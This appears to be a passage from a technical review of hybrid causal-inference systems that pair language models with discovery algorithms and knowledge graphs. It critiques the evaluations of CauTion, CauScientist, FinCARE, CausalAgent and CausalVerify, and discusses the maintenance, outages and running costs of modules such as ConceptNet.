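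Third, Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the many papers reporting that advice helps used prompts that contained the answers. They gave GPT-4 two versions of background text about 14 published causal networks. One was hand-edited and often stated the causal links outright, and the other came from sources such as Wikipedia. GPT-4 made fewer false claims with the edited text. With either version, a score with a soft prior rejected few of the false claims, so the improvement came from the editing. This shows that a prompt can inflate results, but not how often this has happened in published studies.

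Their rule is hard to follow strictly. In their own system, the model removes pairs of variables that it rates as unlikely to be causally related before the search begins. Unless a later step can restore those pairs, removing them rules out any arrow between the two variables. The results were also modest. GPT-4 improved the search, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 only roughly matched ordinary random changes to the graph.

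The rule also has a drawback, because data alone cannot determine the direction of the causal link between age and drug, as the hospital example showed. That direction has to come from another source, and when the source is a language model, the practical question is how to limit or check its advice.

### CauTion: asking only about disputed arrows

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, limit the advice to cases where the algorithms disagree. The system works in four steps:

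1. It runs PC, GES and CAMML (a Bayesian search program) on the data, and accepts the result for every pair of variables on which all three agree.
2. It tests the language model on up to 30 of those agreed pairs to estimate its accuracy, and tests each algorithm against the majority of the others.
3. It settles the disputed pairs by a weighted vote, asking the model only if its answer could change the outcome.
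4. If the graph contains a loop, the model chooses an uncertain arrow to reverse or remove.

The model's weight in the vote is

α = a³ / (a³ + b³)

where a is the model's estimated accuracy minus 0.5 and b is the same for the algorithms. The system calculates separate weights for whether an arrow exists and which way it points.

The formula gives the model more influence than one might expect. If the algorithms are 90% accurate and the model 80%, α is about 0.30. When two algorithms vote for an arrow, and the third algorithm and the model vote against it, support for the arrow is 0.70 × 2/3, or 0.47. The system then leaves the arrow out, so the less accurate model has overridden the majority of the algorithms. If the errors of all four were independent, the odds would favour the arrow by 9 to 4. However, the algorithms are probably less accurate on disputed pairs than they are on average,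 so the formula may still work well in practice.

Peng and colleagues tested CauTion with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on published networks, using 5,000 artificial cases from each. The table shows the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to get the correct graph, so lower is better.

| Network | Variables | Correct arrows | PC | GES | Best rival with a language model | CauTion |
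|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 13 |
| Water | 32 | 66 | 55 | 47 | 42 | 39 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Barley | 48 | 84 | 56 | 54 | 57 | 43 |
| Win95pts | 76 | 112 | 72 | 40 | 69 | 28 |

These results weaken the argument about guarantees. PC's guarantee assumes unlimited data, and with 5,000 cases PC still made 72 errors on a network with 112 arrows, so it was not very reliable even without the advice.

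Part of CauTion's advantage comes from using three algorithms. A simple majority vote among them, with no language model, did better than the individual algorithms. Letting the model settle every disputed pair did worse than the majority vote on Alarm and Win95pts. This suggests that the model is less reliable on disputed pairs than on agreed ones, although CauTion's accuracy estimate assumes that it is equally reliable on both. The weighted vote beat both alternatives, so limiting the model's influence seems to help.

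Restricting the model to disputed pairs also prevents it from correcting mistakes that the algorithms share. On Water, the algorithms agreed on 465 of the 496 pairs and were wrong on about 34 of them (7.3%). The final graph had 39 errors, so most were probably in pairs that the model was never shown. Long and colleagues' 2023 method, which uses the model only to orient the edges that PC leaves undirected, has a similar problem. It left PC's 72 errors on Win95pts unchanged and raised the number on Barley from 56 to 61.

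A graph with fewer wrong arrows can still be worse for predicting interventions. The structural intervention distance counts the ordered pairs of variables for which a graph implies the wrong causal effect. On the Win95pts network, GES did better on this measure than CauTion without using a language model. Its distance was between 179 and 230, depending on how one orients the lines it leaves open, and CauTion's was 343. The paper's text nevertheless states that CauTion beat all the statistical methods on every measure. GES probably did better because it found 84% of the correct arrows and CauTion only 77%. A missing arrow can hide a confounder, as in the clinic example, whereas an extra one often does little harm to an estimate.

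The published networks may also be in the model's training data, so the team built a new network about airport delays, with 15 variables and 23 arrows. CauTion made two errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made five when it received only the variable names and a table of correlations. But both graphs implied the wrong effect for eight pairs of variables. The hybrid therefore had only a small advantage over the prompted approach on this small network with self-explanatory variable names.

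Results depend heavily on which language model gives the advice. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o samples from Alarm, and its graph needed 232 corrections. When Peng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlations for the same network, its graph needed 16. With the same correlation prompt, the number of corrections ranged from 13 for the best of six models to 562 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used different prompts, but results from 2024 models clearly shouldn't be treated as conclusive evidence of what current models can do. CauTion had the lowest SHD on every network with all six models, and its results varied little from model to model.

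### CauScientist: testing each suggestion against the data

*CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two causal graphs, one from a discovery algorithm and one from the language model, and picks the one with the better BIC score. The model then suggests adding, deleting or reversing an arrow. A program rejects suggestions that are impossible or create a loop, scores the rest against the data, and accepts only those that improve the score. The next prompt lists the rejected suggestions so that the model doesn't repeat them.

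Only 31.2% of Qwen3-32B's suggestions and 21.1% of Qwen3-14B's passed the check. Another 40.1% of Qwen3-32B's suggestions failed because they made no structural sense, such as those that tried to delete an arrow that wasn't there. The rest worsened the score or left it unchanged.

The table shows the average number of corrections needed when the system used Qwen3-32B and FCI, an algorithm related to PC that allows for hidden confounders.

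| Network | Qwen3-32B alone | FCI alone | CauScientist with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.0 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Asia | 1.4 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Child | 25.4 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Alarm | 61.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 |

The hybrid did better than both of its parts only on Child, and only by 0.2. The language model alone did better on Cancer and Asia. The hybrid's large improvement over FCI on Cancer mostly reflects a broken baseline. FCI had 20% precision and 100% recall on that network, which has five variables and four arrows, so it must have output 20 arrows, one in each direction between every pair of variables.

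The results were better with AVICI, a neural network trained to infer graphs from data. The hybrid reduced AVICI's errors from 3.4 to 0.4 on Asia and from 19.4 to 17.8 on Alarm, and it beat the language model alone on both. The method can therefore help, but it needs a reasonable algorithm as its starting point.

A more basic limit of a check based on BIC is that equivalent graphs get the same score on observational data, and CauScientist accepts only changes that improve the score. If the hospital's graph contained drug → age, the model could correctly suggest reversing the arrow and the program would reject the change, even though the model was included to provide this kind of knowledge. This did not happen in the experiments because the data included interventions on every variable in turn, which can separate equivalent graphs. A hospital couldn't collect such data because it can't set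 its patients' ages.

### FinCARE: advice from company reports

*FinCARE* (Michel, Arun and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a knowledge graph. It used Qwen3-235B to extract 3,419 causal claims from the annual reports of 96 companies, such as the claim that market risk affects revenue growth. Claims that many companies made with confidence became required arrows (11 in total), and rare or weakly supported claims became forbidden arrows (119). The language model also suggested causes that the graph lacked.

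The test used artificial data on 500 firms, with 18 variables and 29 correct arrows. The table shows F1 scores for the arrows.

| Algorithm | Alone | With the knowledge graph and the language model |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.459 | 0.622 |
| GES | 0.367 | 0.735 |
| NOTEARS | 0.163 | 0.759 |

These gains are large, but the advice was unusually good. The knowledge graph contained 23 of the 29 correct arrows, and the paper labels its data generator "KG-Informed". If the same knowledge shaped both the advice and the data, the experiment shows that an algorithm does better when it is given most of the answer. Real company reports might omit important causes or repeat common mistakes. FinCARE also treats rarely mentioned links as forbidden, although a company may have no reason to mention a true cause.

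The data have little chance of correcting the advice. PC skips its independence tests for required arrows, and NOTEARS raises their weights until they pass the cutoff. For GES, the paper describes the advice as a soft constraint worth about 50 BIC points per required arrow. On the usual scales, 50 points correspond to odds of at least 70 billion to one (e²⁵), which few datasets could outweigh. The printed formula gives even larger values than the text, with 100 points instead of 50 for a required arrow and a penalty of 2,000 instead of 200 for a forbidden one. Wu and colleagues warn about arbitrary bonuses like these.

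One of FinCARE's formulas seems to work backwards. PC deletes a link when the p-value of an independence test is above a threshold. FinCARE lowers this threshold for links that the knowledge graph supports, from 0.15 to 0.067 for a strongly supported one, which makes PC more likely to delete them. At a p-value of 0.10, PC would delete a strongly supported link but keep an unsupported one. The gain for PC therefore probably comes from the required and forbidden arrows.

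An ablation with NOTEARS, in which five model-based components were removed one at a time, gives some idea of how much the language model's own suggestions add. Only the component that suggests missing causes mattered, and removing it lowered the F1 score by 0.076. Another component received all the required and forbidden arrows in its prompt, and removing it made no detectable difference. The knowledge graph was useful when the algorithm enforced it, but not when a model only read it. Enforcement is also riskier if the graph is wrong, and the experiments did not include deliberately false advice.

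### CausalAgent and the protein data

Other systems use the language model as the operator. Zhu, Chen and Cai (2026), in *CausalAgent*, built a system in which a user uploads a data file and asks a question in ordinary language. It uses the model GLM-4.6 in three roles:

1. A data agent checks the file, summarises the variables and rates how suitable the data are for causal analysis.
2. A structure agent chooses a discovery algorithm, either PC or one that allows for hidden confounders, and runs it through a standard interface for external tools.
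3. A reporting agent explains the graph, drawing on a searchable collection of causal inference textbooks.

If the graph contains a loop, the language model suggests which arrows to change. This is a form of later repair, so it also has the advice problem.

The demonstration used measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, a dataset researchers often use to test discovery algorithms. The system chose PC, drew a graph and wrote a report that named the proteins Akt and PKA as master regulators and recommended them as priorities for drug studies. The user then asked how the protein Erk would change after an intervention on another protein, Mek, and the system answered from the graph and its background knowledge.

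This shows that the parts work together and that someone without programming skills can get from a file to a report, but not that the report is right. Zhu and colleagues give no score against the reference graph, no repeated runs and no comparison with an analyst or with GLM-4.6 alone. In the graph that researchers usually treat as correct for these data, Akt regulates none of the other ten molecules. The answer about Erk could have come from the model's memory, since the link from Mek to Erk is textbook biology. The system cannot yet estimate the size of an effect, which the team leaves to future work.

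### CausalVerify: when the code runs but the answer is wrong

*CausalVerify* is a much more thorough test of models that run analyses. Zhang and colleagues score four layers separately:

1. Method recognition: the model names the right type of study design.
2. Design specification: it chooses the right effect, variables, comparison group and assumptions.
3. Execution: its code runs.
4. Recovery: the resulting estimate matches a reference estimate.

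The tasks cover four designs from economics. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. An event study measures how a quantity, such as a share price, moves around a particular date. An instrumental-variable analysis uses a factor that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as the minimum score for a scholarship.

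The main test of the last two layers has 100 artificial scenarios. For each one, a program generates a dataset with a planted effect, and a standard estimator for that design calculates a reference estimate from the same file that the model will analyse. The test scores the model against this estimate rather than the planted effect because chance variation and the choice of estimator made the two differ by at least 10% in 58 scenarios, and the model shouldn't lose points for that. The model receives the question, a description and a preview of the data, and writes a program in the statistical language R. Its estimate passes if it is within 50% of the reference.

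| Model | Code ran | Estimate passed | Ran but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 88 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| o3 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1-128k) | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| All seven | 426 | 360 | 66 |

Of the programs that ran, 15.5% still failed. More than half of these failures came from Kimi, and without it the failure rate is 8.1% (31 of 381). Of the failed programs, 26 gave no usable estimate, which a careful user would probably notice. The other 40 returned a wrong number, which is more dangerous. Without Kimi, 19 of the 381 programs (5%) returned a wrong number.

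However, the 50% tolerance is generous. If the reference is 10, any answer from 5 to 15 passes. Among programs that run, the share that fail rises to 27.2% when the tolerance is 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 6 in 94 to 22 in 94.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 66 failures by their apparent cause:

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The program reported a coefficient for something else | 26 |
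| It did not report the effect | 15 |
| It used the wrong time window or unit | 11 |
| It reported the wrong stage of an instrumental-variable analysis | 5 |
| It got the cutoff or the sign wrong in a regression discontinuity | 3 |
| Other | 6 |

Most of these mistakes are about which number answers the question. An instrumental-variable analysis, for example, first estimates how the instrument affects the treatment, and then how the treatment affects the outcome. Both stages produce a coefficient, and a model can report the first as if it were the second, even if its arithmetic is correct.

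Programs that did not run were a bigger problem, accounting for 274 of 700 cases. The code failed in 230 of these and was missing in 44. Gemini produced 43 of the 44 answers without code, and most or all of those 43 hit the length limit. Its low score therefore reflects the limit more than its statistical ability.

The 15.5% failure rate also depends on the scoring method. An early version gave 56.1%, and a second gave 33.1%. The final version uses a language model to find the relevant estimate in each program's output. A person checked 44 of its decisions and agreed with the pass or fail result in 39. That 11% error rate is not much smaller than the failure rate the scoring is supposed to measure. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it was the same under the first and final versions.

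### The contribution of the design

In the 23-task paired test described earlier, supplying the reference design raised the nine models' recovery rate from 15.0% to 51.5%. The models had to commit to a design before seeing anything about the data, so they couldn't adjust it to fit. Recovery of the estimate alone, without its standard error, rose from 21.1% to 53.6%, so the rules for standard errors explain little of the gain.

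Most of the failures that remained with the reference design were probably programs that did not run. In the 66 model-task pairs where the code ran both with and without the reference design, supplying it raised recovery from 35.9% to 98.5%, though these were probably easier cases. The models had to write their estimators in Python with only basic data libraries, and GPT-4o never produced a program that ran.

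The quality of the models' own designs is harder to judge. The paper reports that 74.9% had no critical error, but the figure was 12.3% before the team removed mismatches it considered unfair to the models, and the team decided which to remove after seeing the verdicts. Claude models also helped to build the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. The other models still recovered 39.4% of the estimates with the reference designs, up from 9.3% with their own. On two newer tasks where the team had fixed all the rules in advance, however, the whole gain came from the Claude models. The others recovered 0.5% of the estimates with their own designs and none with the reference design.

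### From running code to a sound estimate

If a program runs, the computer could read the file and carry out the instructions. The model's written conclusions add little further evidence. Simple keyword checks found the correct direction of the effect in the text for 67.8% of the analyses that passed and 60.0% of those that failed.

Agreement between models is not a reliable check either. In an early version of the test, models from two companies both reported an effect of 5.075, where the reference was 1.428. Both had mistakenly applied a standard function to data that covered only part of the necessary range.

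A better check is to copy the benchmark's method and test the program on artificial data with the same columns as the real data and a known effect. If the program reports the wrong coefficient, time window or stage, its estimate will usually differ from the known effect. This takes some effort, but it doesn't require reading every line of the code.

Checking a model on artificial data will not reveal a false assumption, because the data are built to satisfy the assumptions. CausalVerify's instrumental-variable scenarios test whether a model carries out the method correctly, but not whether the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. In a real study, the data usually can't settle this, so someone who knows the subject has to judge it.

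## Maintenance, availability and running costs

The experiments so far tested each hybrid for a short time, while its module was working. Long-term users also depend on the module's maintainers, and they pay for the extra steps with every question. Research papers rarely cover maintenance, so most of the evidence comes from project blogs, mailing lists and status pages. These mainly concern general knowledge graphs and other data services, not causal modules.

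### ConceptNet since 2019

ConceptNet, where CARE-CA looks up its facts, has a public API, which lets other programs query it over the internet. Speer (2021), whose blog covers the project up to April of that year, reports that the API and the website together received over 250,000 queries a day when version 5.7 came out in April 2019. The previous version had some downtime because users had begun to send queries that were too difficult for its database. The developers had also taken shortcuts to keep the database fast, which made some queries return mostly words beginning with "a" or "b". For a hybrid, this is worse than downtime, because the results look normal but give the model a skewed selection of facts.

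ConceptNet itself depends on outside sources. Most of the links in version 5.5 came from Wiktionary, and a program extracts facts from its entries. By the time version 5.8 was released in May 2020, the English Wiktionary had changed its formatting, and the program could no longer read new entries. So the release updated the French and German material from the 2016 versions to the 2020 versions but left the English material unchanged.

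On 16 April 2021, Speer left Luminoso, the company behind ConceptNet. According to the blog's last post, Speer could no longer update that copy of the site, but "ConceptNet will continue" and future news would appear at a different address.

There are few signs of activity after that. The home page of ConceptNet's wiki dates from 24 May 2021. In June, a new user, Basaldúa (2021), asked in *An updated prebuilt graph of version 5.8* why the latest ready-made download was still version 5.7 when the website listed 5.8. The thread shows no reply. According to ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, the code had 42 open issues in September 2024 and had not changed since January 2023.

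People still use the data. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), a study of whether one sentence follows from another, takes its background knowledge from version 5.7, which was over seven years old by then.

None of this shows whether the public API works today. The wiki recommends it as a quick way to get started, but that advice is years old. A developer who wants to rely on the API should test it for a few weeks first.

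### Modules that disappear

ConceptNet (2018) reports that the Microsoft Concept Graph, formerly Probase, had recently shut down. Probase was a collection of "is a" statements that a program had extracted automatically. The winning system in a contest on telling related words apart used it and scored 0.75, against the ConceptNet team's 0.74. Anyone who wanted to rebuild that system would have needed an existing copy of Probase, which companies were unlikely to have because its owners never released it for non-academic use.

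Temporary outages are easier to measure. KnowWhereGraph is a knowledge graph about places and the environment, and its *Incidents* (2025) logs interruptions from 1 July to 20 August 2025. The address where programs send their queries went down four times on 18 August, first for almost two hours, then twice for two or three minutes, and finally for 44.6 hours. These outages make up 3.9% of the 50 days in the log. If a hybrid needed two such services at once, and they failed independently at this rate, it would be unavailable nearly 8% of the time.

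When the long outage began, the query address, the public workbench, two applications and the developers' test server all went down within about a minute. The log has no entry for the main website on those days, so it may have stayed up. A hybrid should therefore check its module by sending it a real query rather than by loading the website's home page.

OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, had an outage of about six hours in January 2026. Priem (2026), in *Following up on yesterday's API outage*, apologised to teams that used the service in "production systems, demos, and customer work".

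We can't estimate from these incidents how often causal hybrids fail in use, because neither service is causal. An estimate would require a systematic count of hybrids, their hours of service and their failures, and we know of no such count.

The harm from an outage depends on what the hybrid does without its module. If the module adds five points of accuracy and the hybrid switches to the prompted approach during outages, KnowWhereGraph's outage rate of 3.9% would lower average accuracy by only about 0.2 points (0.039 × 5). The hybrid also has to stop calling the tool when it switches, since GPT-4.1-mini did much worse on arithmetic with a tool that returned placeholders than with no tool. It needs to distinguish a failed query from an empty result, because otherwise outages will go unnoticed.

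### Modules that go stale

*Deep Outdated Fact Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (2024) formally defines a link as outdated if a newer link has the same start and end but a different relation. For example, "the regulator approves the drug" becomes outdated when the regulator withdraws its approval. Both links can be in the graph at once, so a search may return either or both.

This definition misses changes to the entity at the end of a link. If a factory switches suppliers, the relation "supplied by" stays the same and only the supplier changes. A program that applied the definition literally would not flag the old supplier.

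Facts such as "heavy rain causes flooding" rarely go out of date, which is probably one reason why a 2019 version of ConceptNet is still useful. A graph about Bitcoin prices or approved medicines becomes outdated much faster.

### Modules that change silently

Chitkara (2024), in *Access to Earlier ConceptNet Version*, wanted to update a study based on similarity scores from ConceptNet's API from around June 2019, but none of the files on the website reproduced them. Saved results for "tea kettle" in the Wayback Machine showed that the API had used the same data since May 2020 and that two earlier versions were missing from the website. Catherine Havasi, one of ConceptNet's developers, replied that the team probably had no old versions because they would have taken a lot of storage space.

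Those scores came from word vectors, which represent meanings as lists of numbers, but ConceptNet's links changed too, so the same query can return different facts before and after version 5.8. Before that release, the language code for Malay also covered Indonesian. Afterward, a program that requested Malay words would still have received an answer, but without the Indonesian ones. The release also filtered out links based on offensive or obsolete meanings. Speer found no significant effect on the project's own benchmarks, and most users would call this an improvement.

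Including a version number in the query address did not prevent such changes. ConceptNet's developers hosted only one version at a time and redirected addresses with an older version number to a newer one, according to 2015 documentation quoted by CodeProject.

### What a fixed copy solves, and what it costs

A developer can avoid some of these problems by keeping a copy of one version.

| Problem | What a fixed local copy does | What the developer still has to do |
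|---|---|---|
| The module disappears | keeps the hybrid working | store the copy and keep it running |
| It goes stale | nothing, and it also misses later corrections | install updates and test each one |
| It changes silently | keeps results repeatable | record which version produced each result |

A full copy of ConceptNet takes up about 400 GB of disk space, according to *Making a Local Instance of ConceptNet* (2018), and the project's own instructions call for 30 GB of memory to build the data. PyPI's *conceptnet lite* describes a lighter package with a database of just over 9 GB, which users can build in a couple of hours or download ready-made. The lighter copy should be enough for a hybrid like CARE-CA, which only looks up links.

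Fixing the version without storing the data is cheaper but gives less protection. PyKEEN, a software library for machine learning on knowledge graphs, downloads ConceptNet 5.7 from a single web address with the version number in the file name. The contents should therefore stay the same, but new installations will fail if the file disappears. A public archive such as Zenodo is a safer source. It holds the raw data for version 5.8 (ConceptNet, 2020), but someone has to build a working database from it. Copying the data is legal because its licence lets anyone share it, according to ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*.

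### The connection to the language model

A local copy does not protect the connection between the module and the language model, and *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* shows that this connection can be sensitive. In Structured Thinking, the model submits its graph through a tool call. The developer can require this call or let the model decide whether to make it.

| GPT-5.4-mini on Corr2Cause | F1 | Typical reasoning, six variables | Graphs with at least one arrow |
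|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, no tool call | 85.4 | not reported | none written |
| Tool call forced | 74.7 | about 800 tokens | 42% |
| Tool call requested in the prompt | 88.6 | about 5,600 tokens | 96% |

Forcing the call made the model cut its reasoning short, so it often submitted a graph without working out any directions. Changing the setting and adding an instruction to the prompt raised the score by almost 14 points, more than four times the method's gain over the baseline. A team that tested only the forced version would have concluded that writing a graph lowers the model's score.

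GPT-5.4-mini is no longer available, which shows that the language model can become unavailable as well as the module. The team repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Terra and measured an accuracy of 91.05% when the call was forced and 90.79% when it was not. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of forcing the call runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.3. Forcing the call is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on this model's accuracy, but the result may not hold for the next model.

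In the repeat, only 1,098 of the 1,162 items reached the second turn, where the model answers the question, under both settings. The other 64 were counted as errors and made up about three fifths of the total. Accuracy was about 96% on the items that did reach the second turn. If the system had fallen back on an ordinary prompt for the other 64, the model would probably have answered many of them correctly.

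Switching to another language model can also require new code. The team's software uses different wrappers for Qwen and Mistral models because the two model families mark their reasoning and tool calls differently. For Gemma 4 31B, the team had to stop strictly enforcing the form because the available software was unreliable with that model.

### Tokens, time and indexing

Few papers measure what a hybrid or a written graph costs to run, and the available figures use different baselines.

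| System | Compared with | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structured Thinking | one turn with instructions | about 2 times the tokens and 1.5 times the time |
| CogniRAG | apparently HyperRAG | 30–40% more indexing and about 50% more time per answer |
| DoVerifier on CLadder | no comparison | milliseconds per search |

Structured Thinking is worth the extra tokens if each additional correct answer is valuable. With it, Qwen3.5-27B answered about 26 more of the 1,162 items correctly, averaged over three runs. It roughly doubled the number of tokens, so each additional correct answer took about as many tokens as 44 ordinary ones. The running time increased less than the token count because the team processed many questions together, so a single user might wait longer. A fair comparison would let the prompted approach use the same number of tokens, for example on a second attempt.

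CogniRAG must index the collection, which includes building the graph, before anyone asks a question, and it then answers more slowly for every user. If the baseline took four seconds, CogniRAG would take about six. The paper lists real-time updating of the graph as future work, so a collection that changes every day could need repeated indexing. Despite this extra work, the gains over HyperRAG were small on the more objective measures.

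The only running-cost figure for a causal checker is DoVerifier's, and it covers the search alone, on very small graphs. On problems of that size, a checker uses almost no computation compared with the language model. Choosing among eight attempts, as Vaidya and colleagues did with DoVerifier, adds far more computation, because the model has to write roughly eight times as much text as for a single answer.
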